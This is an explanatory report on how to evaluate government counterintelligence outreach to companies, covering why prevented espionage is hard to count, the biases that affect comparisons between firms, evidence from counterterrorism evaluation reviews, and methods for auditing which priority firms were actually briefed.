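# Measuring whether counterintelligence outreach to private industry works

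## What counterintelligence outreach is and what it is meant to change

Counterintelligence outreach is government work to help outside organisations resist foreign spying. Officials brief companies, publish warnings, run awareness campaigns and stay in regular contact with corporate security staff. They hope that employees will recognise and report attempts to recruit them or obtain protected information, and keep that information safe. Agencies in the United States and the United Kingdom have done this for years, but it is much easier to describe their activity than to tell whether it prevents any theft.

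Counterintelligence is a wider field than outreach. *Executive Order 12333*, the presidential order that governs American intelligence agencies, defines it as information and activity meant to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" espionage, sabotage and similar acts on behalf of foreign powers or terrorist groups. Much of that is secret work against foreign intelligence services. Outreach is mainly meant to "protect", but it can also help with the other aims, since a company's report of an odd message may start an investigation.

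Economic espionage is the kind of spying that most concerns companies. *Economic espionage* in the U.S. Code (2021) defines the crime as stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. The section does not cover theft for a purely commercial rival, but it does cover attempts and conspiracies, so a person can commit the crime even if no secret is taken. Outreach covers a broader category called the approach, which is any attempt by or for a foreign state to recruit an employee or obtain protected information from a firm. For example, officials want employees to notice a fake recruiter's friendly first message, even though sending it may break no law.

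### Four forms of outreach

Public awareness campaigns are aimed at the general public. In 2026 the FBI released a video in which Roman Rozhavsky, who leads its counterintelligence division, described "virtual recruitment". Mondaq's *FBI Warns Of Evolving Tactics In Trade Secret Theft And Economic Espionage* describes how foreign officers and their helpers pose as online consulting companies, sometimes with AI-generated personas, and ask first for something harmless, such as a research paper, and later for company secrets. A video like this costs little per viewer, but view counts would not show how many viewers hold anything a foreign service wants.

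A sector briefing goes to one industry at a time, often at a conference. The organisers of a May 2026 meeting of security technology companies and officials booked Joshua Obstfeld, the FBI's senior counterintelligence executive for external engagement, as their opening keynote speaker (Security Today, 2026). Agencies can also brief a sector in writing. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies issued a joint advisory to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. It warned that Chinese firms were extracting the models' capabilities by training their own systems on the outputs, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The advisory was about suspicious use of the models, so an employee who read it would learn little about fake recruiters.

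When officials brief a single company, they can tailor the content to it. The Domestic Security Alliance Council, or DSAC, is a partnership between the FBI and several hundred large companies. DSAC's *Field Office Connectivity* describes how an FBI coordinator arranges meetings between a member company and the local field office, and passes on threat information specific to that company. For example, an agent might tell a battery maker's security team which of its manufacturing processes foreign buyers have been asking about.

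The fourth form is the warning about a specific approach. For example, an agent telephones a firm to say that the consultant who wrote to two of its engineers last week is working for a foreign service. Public examples come mostly from computer security. MeriTalk reported that the FBI's cyber strategy of September 2026 promises direct notifications to organisations under threat. This form differs from the others because the government already knows about the approach, so the firm does not have to detect it. Evaluators can therefore infer little about one form from a result for another, and will have trouble interpreting a total that pools all "engagements".

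### Who does the work, and under what duty

The FBI leads this work inside the United States. Executive Order 12333 instructs it to conduct counterintelligence, and tells the heads of intelligence agencies to facilitate information sharing with private companies "as appropriate". Neither instruction sets how many firms the FBI must brief, or how often. In its latest budget request to Congress, the FBI (2026) describes the job as identifying the assets hostile actors want, engaging the organisations that hold them, and protecting those assets. Most of this contact runs through its 56 field offices. According to an archived FBI page, as of 2022 each office had a private sector coordinator whose tasks included building trust with local companies and learning about their risks.

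The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC), a small body within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has a more explicit duty. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* directs it to carry out and coordinate outreach to the private sector and to coordinate public warnings about intelligence threats. The same law forbids it to run investigations or operations, so someone else has to follow up any approach that a firm reports to it. NCSC increasingly works through public bulletins, such as one from July 2024 on the risks that foreign investors pose to technology startups. Federal News Network's *NCSC seeks to expand counterintelligence outreach* reports that Michael Casey, then its director, said NCSC also tries to keep the message consistent across agencies while each reaches its own niche audience.

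Companies that handle classified information receive outreach from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), but they also have legal reporting duties. DCSA oversees these cleared contractors, which have more than 12,500 approved facilities, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. Under the federal rule *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* (eCFR), a cleared contractor must report suspicious contacts with employees who are eligible to see classified information. These include efforts to draw information out of them and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may have picked them as a target. The contractor sends this information to DCSA in a suspicious contact report. If it learns of actual, probable or possible espionage at one of its sites, it must also promptly send a written report to the nearest FBI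 field office. It can phone first, but the call doesn't replace the written report. The duty to report suspicious contacts depends on the employee's eligibility, so a strange message to an engineer at the same company who isn't eligible may not fall under the rule.

Most other firms are free to ignore the advice they receive through outreach. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Organizational Assessment* (2022), which criticises NCSC's mandate and resources, notes that the centre can give outside bodies only voluntary guidance, and that these bodies need not have a counterintelligence programme. The law firm Steptoe likewise lists contacting law enforcement as something for companies to consider in its advice to clients about the Rozhavsky video.

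Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) distributes Think Before You Link, a campaign for employers to run themselves, about fake profiles on networking sites. Behavioural scientists and security specialists at NPSA's predecessor, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), designed it, and the government's chief security officer launched it across the civil service in April 2021, according to CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021). A poster in NPSA's *Think before you link* pack lists four steps for staff: recognise the profile, realise the threat, report it to their security manager and remove the contact. The first report therefore goes to the employer, and the government learns of it only if the employer passes it on. The pack's timetable allows four to six weeks to win over senior managers, twelve weeks of live campaign, then four weeks in which the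 employer is supposed to evaluate its reporting statistics. Few outreach materials schedule measurement like this, but the timetable doesn't specify what to compare those statistics with.

### The chain from a briefing to a prevented loss

Every form of outreach rests on an assumption about how it works, which agencies seldom spell out. The FBI's *Strategic Partnerships* page, archived in 2012, comes close. It describes two ways that briefing defence contractors helps. Contractors who understand the threat give the FBI more and better information, which the FBI uses to disrupt foreign operations. They also change their own habits and become harder to steal from, whether or not they report anything. The page presents both effects as established but gives no figures for either.

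An evaluator needs to break the theory into smaller steps. Outreach has to reach the right person, that person has to understand it, and the firm then has to change something. When an approach comes, an employee has to notice it and the firm has to report it. The government then has to respond, and the attempt has to fail or the people behind it have to give up.

Suppose an engineer works for an AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Her software keeps long training runs going when machines break down, and rivals would pay to know how it works. An FBI agent briefs her employer, which is not a cleared contractor. Six weeks later, a recruiter for an overseas consultancy writes to her on a professional networking site and offers $500 for a short paper on "trends in training reliability". The consultancy is a front for a foreign intelligence service.

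The agent spoke to the head of security, a company lawyer and forty staff who chose to attend. The engineer was at another site that day, so the message could have reached her before the recruiter wrote only if someone passed it on. But the head of security, unlike her, can change the company's rules, so a briefing that missed every engineer might still have done some good.

If she had attended, she would also have needed to learn the right lesson. A talk about stolen blueprints and cash in envelopes could leave her thinking that spies ask for secrets, whereas this recruiter asks for an overview of public trends. She needs to understand the pattern Rozhavsky described, in which a harmless first task is followed by harmful ones.

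Next, the company has to act on the briefing. It could require approval for paid outside work, give staff an address for forwarding odd messages, or limit who can copy the training software. The head of security may well agree with the whole briefing but make no changes because a product launch takes up the next two months. This link deserves particular attention because it can prevent a loss even when all the later links fail. If the engineer cannot copy the full code without a colleague's approval, the recruiter will get less from her even if she never suspects anything.

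Then she has to notice that something is wrong. Engineers like her may hear from several genuine recruiters a week, and AI tools have removed the clumsy English that used to give fake ones away. DCSA (2026) warned that foreign services exploit hiring and expert consultations, both ordinary parts of business, to reach people in cleared industry. She might write the paper, take the money, and become suspicious only when the second request is for her company's failure logs. That still counts as noticing, but it comes after she already has something to hide.

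The engineer must first decide whether to report the message to her employer, which would mean admitting that she was talking to a recruiter. Her employer must then decide whether to tell the FBI. Companies are sometimes reluctant to call the bureau after an incident, according to Federal News Network's *FBI building relationships with private sector to improve cybersecurity responses*, and field offices brief nearby firms partly to build the rapport that makes such a call easier. Her company is free not to report the message, whereas a cleared contractor would have to report one like it if the recipient were an employee with access to classified information.

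If the report does arrive, an agent may recognise the consultancy from another company's report and warn a dozen firms within days, or the report may sit in a queue until the account has disappeared.

Even a quick response does not guarantee the last link. The engineer stops replying, but the recruiter writes instead to a colleague who left the company a month ago and remembers how the software works. The foreign service gets the information even though its attempt to recruit the engineer failed. An attempt could also fail because the recruiter loses interest for reasons unrelated to the briefing, the report or the FBI.

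The chain can also be shorter. If the engineer deletes the first message, the attempt on her fails and no agency hears of it. A warning about a specific approach skips most of the early links, because the agent tells the company what to look for.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five links in this chain, from reaching the right person to reporting, has an 80% chance of success if the earlier links have succeeded. Only about a third of approaches (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33) would then lead to a report by this route, even though each link looks fairly strong. An evaluator would also have to account for people who would have noticed and reported the message without a briefing, whom this calculation omits.

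### Output, outcome, counterfactual and indicator

Programme evaluation has four terms that distinguish these questions. An output is what the programme does. The agent's visit to the AI developer is an output, and so is the attendance of forty people. Agencies usually have good records of outputs, and the numbers can be large. GAO reports that government and contractor personnel completed 677,748 courses related to DCSA's industrial security programme in fiscal year 2025, with contractors accounting for about half. This figure counts an employee once for each course completed, and it does not measure what anyone did differently afterwards.

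An outcome is a change the programme causes. Some outcomes come early, such as a new rule on paid consulting or a faster report. The most important one, fewer losses, comes last. It can be hard to tell whether the programme caused a change. If the engineer reports the recruiter two days after his message, that is an outcome of the briefing only if she would otherwise have reported him later or not at all. She might have reported him just as quickly without the briefing because she had read a newspaper story about fake consultancies the week before.

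The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same firms without the outreach. Nobody can observe it, because a firm either had the briefing or did not. An evaluator has to estimate it from a comparison, such as similar firms that had no briefing or the same firm's earlier record, and the estimate is only as reliable as the match between that comparison and the briefed firm.

An indicator is something measurable that stands in for an outcome that is hard to observe. The number of days between a suspicious message and the employee's report could be one. The FBI already tracks what it calls key performance indicators across its divisions, but a number with that label is not necessarily a good indicator. A good indicator changes when the outcome changes and otherwise stays roughly constant. The raw number of reports from a company can mislead because it rises if employees become more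 alert, but also if foreign services send more messages. Indicators for the early links in the chain, such as attendance or a quiz after the briefing, are easy to collect but many steps removed from any prevented theft. Those near the end of the chain are closer to what the agencies care about, but they depend on events that both the spies and the companies have reasons to keep quiet.

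## Why prevented espionage cannot simply be counted

Investigators can sometimes trace a stolen file to a rival's server, but they have nothing to trace if no theft happened. If an AI developer loses nothing in the year after its FBI briefing, the briefing may have stopped three thefts, or perhaps no foreign service tried. The company's records would look the same in both cases, because they don't show what would have happened without the briefing.

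American officials have known about this problem for decades. In 1996 the National Counterintelligence Policy Board asked the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) to review whether briefings on foreign spying were effective. For *Foreign Intelligence Threat Awareness Programs* (1998), PERSEREC's researchers surveyed 1,401 people who had just attended a briefing, sat in on 61 briefings and interviewed 60 representatives of government contractors. They concluded that the programmes were "generally effective", but wrote that nobody could truly measure whether a briefing had protected any sensitive information or deterred any would-be spy. Instead, the researchers rated the briefings and asked people what they thought of them. About three-quarters of the audience ratings were excellent or above average. These ratings are good evidence that the speakers did their job well, but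 audiences could have given the same ratings even if the briefings had prevented no thefts.

### The same number of reports can mean success or failure

A tempting substitute is to count the approaches that firms report. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = approaches × share noticed × share of those reported

The reporting rate is the product of the two shares. An agency knows how many reports it received, but usually none of the quantities on the right side of the equation.

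Suppose foreign services make 100 approaches to a group of firms in a year. Employees notice 20% of them and firms report 25% of those, so the FBI receives 5 reports. The bureau then briefs the firms and receives 16 reports the next year. The table shows two ways the increase could happen.

| | Approaches | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the briefing | 100 | 20% | 25% | 5 | 9.5 |
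| Afterwards, if the briefing worked | 80 | 40% | 50% | 16 | 6.4 |
| Afterwards, if it had no effect but approaches rose | 320 | 20% | 25% | 16 | 30.4 |

The last column assumes that a tenth of unreported approaches succeed and that all reported ones fail. If the briefing worked, employees noticed more approaches, firms reported more of what they noticed, and foreign services made fewer attempts. If it had no effect, foreign services tried more than three times as often. Reports to the FBI rise from 5 to 16 in both cases, but losses fall by a third if the briefing worked and more than triple if it didn't.

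A flat count can be just as misleading. If the briefing doubled both shares and also deterred foreign services, so that they made only 25 approaches, the FBI would again receive 5 reports (25 × 40% × 50%). Someone looking at the count would think the briefing had failed, although losses would have dropped from 9.5 to 2.

In practice, some employees report too late and others just delete the message. A briefing that persuaded many people to delete such messages would reduce losses without adding any reports. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs separate evidence about the number of approaches or the share that employees report or delete, for example from an exercise in which staff receive fake approaches.

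### Why comparing losses can also mislead

Reliable figures on losses would avoid this problem, but an evaluator would still have to compare them with something.

Agencies brief the firms most at risk, which is sensible but makes unbriefed firms a poor comparison. For example, an agency might brief twenty firms that foreign services especially want to steal from. Eight of them would normally lose secrets in a given year, and the briefing cuts that to five. Of twenty less interesting firms that get no briefing, two lose secrets. The briefed firms have more than twice as many losses as the others, even though the briefing prevented three.

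When firms choose whether to take part, the bias can go in the opposite direction, because those that volunteer may already take security seriously. In PERSEREC's study of industry, officials of contractor associations selected the facilities. The researchers invited 173 of these facilities, 80 were willing to take part, and 60 gave interviews. A security director who agrees to a long telephone interview about spy briefings probably cares more about them than one who ignores the invitation. The researchers said that the sample did not represent industry as a whole.

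A firm briefed after a bad year will tend to have a better year next, even if the briefing does nothing. Suppose 100 firms each have a one-in-ten chance of suffering a theft in any year. About ten suffer one this year, and the FBI briefs those ten. Next year only about one of the ten will have another theft, even if the briefing has no effect. The fall from ten to one comes entirely from choosing firms that had just had a theft, but it could be mistaken for the result of the briefing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An evaluator can guard against it by looking at several years before the briefing, or at firms that had an equally bad year and got no briefing.

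Spies may also respond to a briefing by moving to another firm. The clearest example of such displacement comes from counterterrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) pooled studies of the metal detectors and passenger screening that airports introduced in the early 1970s. Hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period, usually three months, but other attacks such as bombings and hostage-takings rose by about 6.8. Counting only hijackings would have made the screening look like a clear success. These figures are rough because several of the studies used the same data and their time periods varied, and Lum and colleagues describe their averages as illustrative.

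A briefing can appear to prevent theft when it only displaces it to another firm. Suppose two robotics firms would each lose four designs a year to a foreign intelligence service. The FBI briefs one of them, and the service shifts half its effort there to the other. The briefed firm now loses two designs and the unbriefed firm loses six. Comparing the two suggests that the briefing saved four designs, but the briefed firm lost only two fewer than it would have, and the country still lost eight. To detect displacement, an evaluator would need to follow the firms that spies might turn to next, such as the briefed firm's suppliers and competitors.

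Some thefts come to light only years later, and some never do. If an engineer copies training code in 2027 and her employer finds out in 2031, an evaluation finished in 2028 will count that employer as a success. Recent programmes can therefore look better than old ones because investigators have had less time to discover thefts. A good briefing can also make the figures look worse. A security team that has learned what to look for may search its old access logs and discover a theft from three years earlier, which is then counted as a loss after the briefing. Recording each loss under the date of the theft would correct for that. Giving every group of firms the same number of years for thefts to surface would make old and new programmes easier to compare, but officials would have to wait years for the results.

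Officials may also take measurements and keep the results secret. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), an internal watchdog, audited the FBI's programme for detecting employees who might betray its secrets. The public version of the *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Insider Threat Program*, which covers April 2014 to March 2017, is only a summary with eight recommendations. The first is that the FBI should "track, summarize, and annually report" the programme's performance metrics "as required". The FBI agreed and said it was developing a system to help collect them. The findings are in a report classified Secret, which DOJ OIG sent to Congress but could not publish. The defence technology site C4ISRNET pointed out that the public got no figures on how many insider threats the FBI had detected or stopped.

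An outsider can reasonably infer from this that the FBI's reporting of metrics fell short of the rules, but cannot tell whether the programme worked. The audit concerned the bureau's own staff, so it is not evidence about outreach to companies, but a classified evaluation of outreach would also leave outsiders unable to tell whether it worked. Agencies can also publicise successes while keeping failures classified, so the cases the public hears about may make their work look more effective than it is.

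### The dispute over whether to measure at all

Some officials think the most important parts of this work cannot be measured in numbers. William Evanina, then the director of NCSC, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the centre's leverage was "reliant upon the power of persuasion". Other NCSC officials said that much of their influence came from personal relationships. They were talking about other government agencies, but the point applies at least as well to companies, which NCSC has no power to direct. Two years of visits may lead a security director to trust an agent enough to phone her when something odd happens, but a tally of the visits would not show that trust. Evanina said that NCSC instead used the data it gathered on government counterintelligence programmes to make "a qualitative assessment of performance".

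NCSC officials also gave the committee more practical reasons for not measuring performance. The national counterintelligence strategy contains no performance measures, and Mike Orlando, then the acting director, said that NCSC lacked the authority to set them. Others said that NCSC could not realistically evaluate how well companies and universities followed the strategy, because such evaluations take a lot of time and it already struggled to evaluate the intelligence agencies. These are reasons to give the job to an organization with more staff and authority, but they don't show that the job is impossible.

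Targets could also distort the work. An FBI field office that must give 200 briefings a year will be drawn to large, friendly audiences. A small firm that makes a critical component might need five visits before it trusts the agent, and those visits would add little to the total. A target for reports could be worse, since firms might forward every unfamiliar foreign email to help their local agent. PERSEREC found a similar problem in federal agencies, which had to run awareness programmes whether or not their managers believed in them. Some managers reportedly treated the programmes as a "check-the-box requirement", and such managers could meet an attendance target without making anyone more alert.

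Auditors accept that measurement is difficult but still expect agencies to attempt it. The Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) air marshal programme, which puts armed officers on some flights, cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015. Officials told auditors that deterring attacks was one of the programme's main contributions, but they had no data on whether it did so and said that deterrence is difficult to measure. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) replied that agencies are expected under federal law to assess whether their programmes are effective, and that GAO and the White House budget office had already suggested ways of measuring deterrence.

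TSA's parent department accepted the recommendation. From 2018 to 2021 TSA staff studied "threat shifting", which is how adversaries change their plans in response to the security they perceive. They wanted to learn how the visibility or predictability of a security measure could steer this displacement towards choices that suited the defenders. Officials said they drew on the results when they considered screening aviation workers, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented. TSA had called deterrence hard to measure but found a useful way to study it, although GAO's public account gives no estimate of how many attacks the air marshals deter.

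TSA officials gave a similar explanation for not having fully assessed the rules that select airline passengers for extra screening. According to HSToday, a homeland security news site, they had tried one method: counting passengers selected under a programme called Quiet Skies who later appeared on the government's terrorist watchlist. That method left out 93% of the screening rules. One suggested alternative was to analyse the results of the extra screening TSA was already doing. Agencies that run outreach may also have neglected existing data, such as the dates when firms called them.

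Some of the reluctance may come from unfamiliarity rather than principle. At a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Field Evaluation in the Intelligence and Counterintelligence Context* (2010), the researcher David Mandel recalled proposing to a military research board that it study whether analytic methods work. The organisation used a well-known technique for weighing competing hypotheses, but its leaders had never heard of research on whether it worked. Once they understood the idea, they funded the work generously.

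Many practitioners want better measures too. INSA, an association for the US intelligence and national security community, argues that clear metrics help managers of insider threat programmes justify their budgets, but acknowledges that many organisations struggle to find metrics that show what these programmes are worth. Even PERSEREC, which had said that the ultimate test was out of reach, recommended that managers develop and use measures of effectiveness.

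The practitioners' objections are strongest against using a single number to decide an office's budget or an agent's promotion. They are much weaker against measurement in general, because even trust has observable effects. For example, a security director who trusts her FBI contact may call about a suspicious approach within a day instead of a month. The National Academy of Sciences' *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012), which covers a programme to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction, cautions that an indirect measure like this usually misses important aspects of what it stands for. The time a firm takes to call doesn't account for approaches its employees never noticed, so an evaluator would need other measures too.

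### What reviews of counterterrorism research found

Counterterrorism programmes also try to prevent rare and hidden acts, and researchers have searched thoroughly for sound evaluations of them. Lum and colleagues carried out one of the earliest reviews for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. They found more than 20,000 reports on terrorism, but only 354 showed any sign of containing an evaluation, and just seven contained one that was at least moderately rigorous. Those seven studies showed no consistent sign that the measures reduced terrorism, and military retaliation was followed by more attacks in the short run. Programmes that nobody evaluates can therefore do harm as well as waste money. A clumsy counterintelligence briefing, for example, might lead employees to suspect colleagues because of their nationality.

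Researchers have since produced more evidence, but little of it concerns the outcomes that matter most. Sydes, Hine and colleagues (2023), in *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism*, screened 63,763 records of work by police, courts and prisons and found 70 eligible studies, including 16 randomised trials. This total is not directly comparable with the seven from 2006, because the two searches covered different programmes and the later one accepted any outcome, such as cooperation between agencies. Only 14 of the studies measured the number of terrorist incidents, and only one measured displacement or the spread of benefits to neighbouring targets.

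The closest parallel to outreach is police work that builds ties with communities. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (Neyroud, Aziz and Kubicek, 2024) describes a review that considered 2,273 potential studies of such work and found only one rigorous enough to include. That study evaluated an American programme of community education and referrals run by a Muslim-led organisation. Participants did somewhat better than a comparison group on several survey questions about their own attitudes, but worse on one about making friends with people of other races. The researchers did not follow participants for long enough to show whether the effects lasted, and the survey answers do not show whether the programme prevented any attacks.

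Two more recent reviews found much more research on how programmes operate than on whether they work. Lewis and Marsden (2025), in *Counter-radicalisation case management interventions*, examined 47 studies of programmes that assess and support people at risk of turning to violence. The studies revealed a good deal about how staff carry out each stage, but robust evaluations of the programmes' effects were still missing. *Non‐Criminal Justice Interventions for Countering Cognitive and Behavioural Radicalisation*, a review of work with children and adolescents, included 29 studies of implementation and one of effectiveness. The effectiveness study compared teenagers in an East African city who attended group sessions with others who also received social work visits at home. Those who received the visits were less likely to join a violent group later, which was the outcome that mattered most.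 The result may not apply in other cities, but it shows that researchers can sometimes measure a hidden outcome directly.

Espionage is harder to evaluate than terrorism in one respect, because a copied file may never be discovered, whereas a hijacking is reported the same day. But foreign services probably approach employees far more often than terrorists attack, so an evaluator would have more events to study by looking at how people respond to approaches. Counterterrorism researchers have done little work on the equivalent question. Of the 70 studies that Sydes and colleagues found, only two measured whether citizens were willing to report terrorism to the authorities.

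## Checking who was briefed and whether the right firms were reached

An evaluator should first check which firms were briefed, since a briefing cannot change anything at a firm that never received it. This is also the easiest part of the evaluation, because the agency took part in every briefing and can keep its own records. If those records show that the agency missed most of the important firms, there is little point in paying for a careful study of how the briefings affected the others.

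### How to audit delivery

An auditor first needs a list of the firms the agency ought to reach. Officials should write it before the year begins. If they write it afterwards, they will be tempted to include the firms they happened to visit, and coverage will look high regardless of which firms they reached.

Next, the auditor sorts the agency's log of engagements by company, because agencies tend to log events, such as meetings or phone calls, and one friendly firm can account for dozens of them. Visits to three divisions or subsidiaries of the same aerospace company may be three useful briefings, but they should count as one firm.

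Suppose an agency has 50 priority firms and logs 300 engagements in a year. The auditor finds that these went to 120 different firms, only 30 of which are on the priority list. Only 12 of those 30 had someone in the audience with the authority to change how the company protects itself.

| | Number | Share of the 50 priority firms |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements logged | 300 | – |
| Different firms reached | 120 | – |
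| Priority firms reached | 30 | 60% |
| Priority firms where a decision-maker attended | 12 | 24% |

Useful coverage is therefore 24%, although the agency could truthfully report 300 engagements. If it logged 400 the next year by visiting the same people more often, useful coverage would still be 24%.

The auditor has to decide in advance who counts as a decision-maker, which would usually include a head of security or a research director. The 24% may slightly understate what the briefings achieved, since engineers at the other 18 firms may have learned to recognise a fake recruiter even if nobody briefed there could change a rule. If that was the purpose of the briefings, the auditor should also work out what share of the engineers with access to sensitive work attended. The two figures should not be averaged, because they measure different things.

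Some priority firms also matter more than others. Suppose the agency considers ten of the 50 three times as important as the rest, for a total weight of 70 (10 × 3 + 40 × 1). Decision-makers attended from 12 firms. If one of those 12 is among the ten most important, weighted coverage is 20% (14 ÷ 70). If eight are, it is 40% (28 ÷ 70).

The log should also record why each missing firm was not briefed. Perhaps eight of the 20 turned the agency down and the agency never contacted the other 12. The agency could fix the missed contacts with a few phone calls, but the firms that declined may need to hear from someone else, such as a trade association or a security director they already trust.

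Follow-up is the part of the record officials most easily neglect. For each briefing, the agent should note what the firm said it would do, then call back, perhaps after three months, to ask whether it did. If five of the 12 firms have changed something by then, that is 10% of the priority list. The firms are reporting on themselves, and some might have made the change anyway, but without the call an evaluator would know only that people had attended.

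An agency's log is a biased source because the people who fill it in want the programme to look active. The auditor can check it by calling a random sample of firms from the priority list and asking whether anyone remembers a briefing, who went and what came of it. The sample should include firms that the log shows as missed, since another agency may have briefed them. If three agencies each reach 30 of 50 priority firms, together they could have reached all 50 or only the same 30, and the auditor has to combine their logs to find out which.

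### Choosing the firms that belong on the list

Coverage figures are of little use if the list leaves out the firms that foreign services most want to steal from. Some of the best public evidence on how agencies set priorities concerns universities. GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) examined how three agencies chose which universities to approach about illegal transfers of sensitive technology. Under US export rules, sharing controlled information with a foreign researcher can count as an export, even in an American laboratory. The agencies saw outreach as a key way to enforce these rules.

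GAO analysed the agencies' data and interviewed officials in Washington and 15 field offices. The Commerce Department had not analysed universities' risk levels or identified any risk factors to guide its choices. The Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities, and the FBI sent all its field offices information to help them set priorities, but each agency relied on only one risk factor.

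Ranking firms by one factor can look systematic and still miss obvious targets. Suppose an agency ranks firms by how much they spend on research. A company with 12 employees that makes the only sensor accurate enough for a new missile would be near the bottom, although a foreign service might want its designs more than anything the largest firms have. Adding a second factor, such as how many other firms can make the same product, would move it up the list.

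GAO made three recommendations to Commerce, three to Homeland Security's Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and two to the FBI. The agencies agreed with all eight, and GAO has since closed them as implemented. Commerce adopted three risk factors in June 2022, picked 20 universities to start with and assigned an agent to each. In September 2024 it set up a yearly review of the factors. ICE sent its ranking to every field office, along with the Defense Department's list of cleared universities, and by January 2023 had added another risk factor. The FBI decided its original approach was still relevant, but it identified more factors for field offices to consider and began meeting four academic associations twice a year to discuss risks.

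These changes improved how the agencies choose whom to approach. GAO's closure of the recommendations does not establish that agents then met the right people, or that any university became harder to steal from. But an auditor with access to Commerce's records could now check in an afternoon whether its agents met the right people, by looking at how many of the 20 universities they have met and who attended, whereas before 2022 there was no list to compare the records with.

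Outreach can also miss firms because of where they are located. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024) looked at how the department warns social media companies about foreign attempts to influence American elections. It found that the department had no comprehensive strategy for engaging these companies. The FBI had ongoing relationships with companies in the San Francisco area, where many are based, but not with those elsewhere. This matters partly because the threat was changing, and the inspector general pointed to the growth of foreign-owned platforms.

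The evaluation was about covert influence, not theft from companies, but outreach on spying could easily develop the same gap because field offices handle most of it. An office with a dozen important firms nearby will get to know them, while an important firm hundreds of miles from any other may have no regular contact with an office. The inspector general also found that the department's components share information effectively, but that doesn't show that companies used what they heard.

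### What the Senate committee learned from interviews

The law directs NCSC to carry out and coordinate surveys of how vulnerable the government and the private sector are to foreign intelligence threats, in order to identify what needs protection. These surveys should help it choose which firms to brief, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 2022 that NCSC had not done them for about ten years. Officials gave two reasons, but the heavily redacted public version of the committee's assessment omits them. The committee also found that NCSC had no plan for its outreach, even though its vision document named outreach as its top area for growth. Officials had not settled whether NCSC should send people to conferences and companies itself or write material for other agencies to distribute.

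The committee's staff based these findings on documents and on interviews with dozens of current and former counterintelligence officials. They met the head of every NCSC directorate that supported the counterintelligence mission, staff from FBI headquarters and three of its field offices, and officials from the CIA, DCSA and Britain's MI5. They spoke to only six of the organisations that outreach is supposed to help: three universities, two companies and one research institution.

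Officials at an investment firm, an energy company and a university said they had not received enough briefings on foreign intelligence threats. Most of the industry and academic officials described government outreach as very limited and said any they had encountered came from the FBI. The energy company had received several general cybersecurity briefings from the FBI, so an engagement log would show it as reached several times, even though its officials thought they had heard too little about foreign spying. An auditor would notice the difference only by recording the subject of each briefing as well as its date.

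The committee also reported that many people inside and outside counterintelligence had never heard of NCSC or did not recall seeing its outreach materials, but the footnote cites only two interviews, with the FBI's field offices in New York and Houston. Name recognition is a poor measure of coverage anyway. In 2020, NCSC and the FBI jointly released *The Nevernight Connection*, a film about fake contacts on networking sites. If an engineer learned from it to distrust a flattering job offer, the film would have served NCSC's purpose even if the engineer remembered only that it came from the FBI.

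Interviews like these are a good way to show that a problem exists. If an important energy company says it has not heard enough about foreign spying, outreach to important companies has at least one gap, however many engagements have been counted. Interviews can also reveal causes that a log would not record. For example, a CIA official told the committee that the agency is more limited in warning individual companies, because the information could give one firm an advantage over its competitors, whereas NCSC can remove the sensitive details and warn the whole sector. The CIA later added that it has long-standing programmes for talking to industry within the legal limits.

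But a handful of interviews cannot show how common a problem is. Suppose the committee had drawn its two companies at random from all the important ones, and both said they were under-briefed. If only 22% of those companies were under-briefed, there would still be about a 5% chance of drawing two of them (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, the two interviews would be consistent with any share from about 22% to 100%. The actual evidence is weaker, since the committee does not describe choosing the companies at random. Firms may also say they want more briefings simply because briefings are free.

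The finding that NCSC lacked an outreach plan is better supported, because investigators asked the people who would have written the plan and did not rely on a sample. The committee recommended that NCSC produce a plan covering all the intelligence agencies, with each agency's role and the resources it would need. Auditors could have compared the agencies' records with such a plan.

### What agencies publish about their outreach

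Most published figures correspond to the first row of the table above. The Department of Justice's *Appendix B*, which lists the performance measures in its strategic plan for fiscal years 2022 to 2026, sets the FBI a target of sending 100 threat advisories a year to the private sector. This target is a cybersecurity measure. The plan's counterintelligence measures cover disruptions, prosecutions and reviews of foreign investment, but not outreach.

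A target of 100 advisories a year encourages the FBI to write about two a week. Each advisory would count once whether it went to one company or ten thousand, even if every recipient deleted it. The September 2026 warning to AI developers would count the same as a routine notice about a software flaw.

The department uses better measures for other work. It wants 60% of the FBI's new contacts with foreign anti-corruption agencies to lead to shared information, assistance or a new case. It also wants every US attorney's office to meet local police and community groups at least once a year to discuss preventing hate crimes. The first measure tracks what came of each contact, and the second is calculated from a fixed list of offices. The FBI could adapt both to counterintelligence outreach by reporting the share of priority firms that an agent met during the year, and the share of those firms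 that later provided information or asked for help.

Some states publish counts too. The New Jersey Office of Homeland Security and Preparedness' *Performance Indicators* for fiscal year 2024 include 352 counterintelligence engagements, apparently for 2022, and a target of 400 for 2024. The office could achieve that 14% increase without meeting any new organisations. The indicators also include "new customers reached", which would come closer to a count of distinct organisations, but that line has no numbers.

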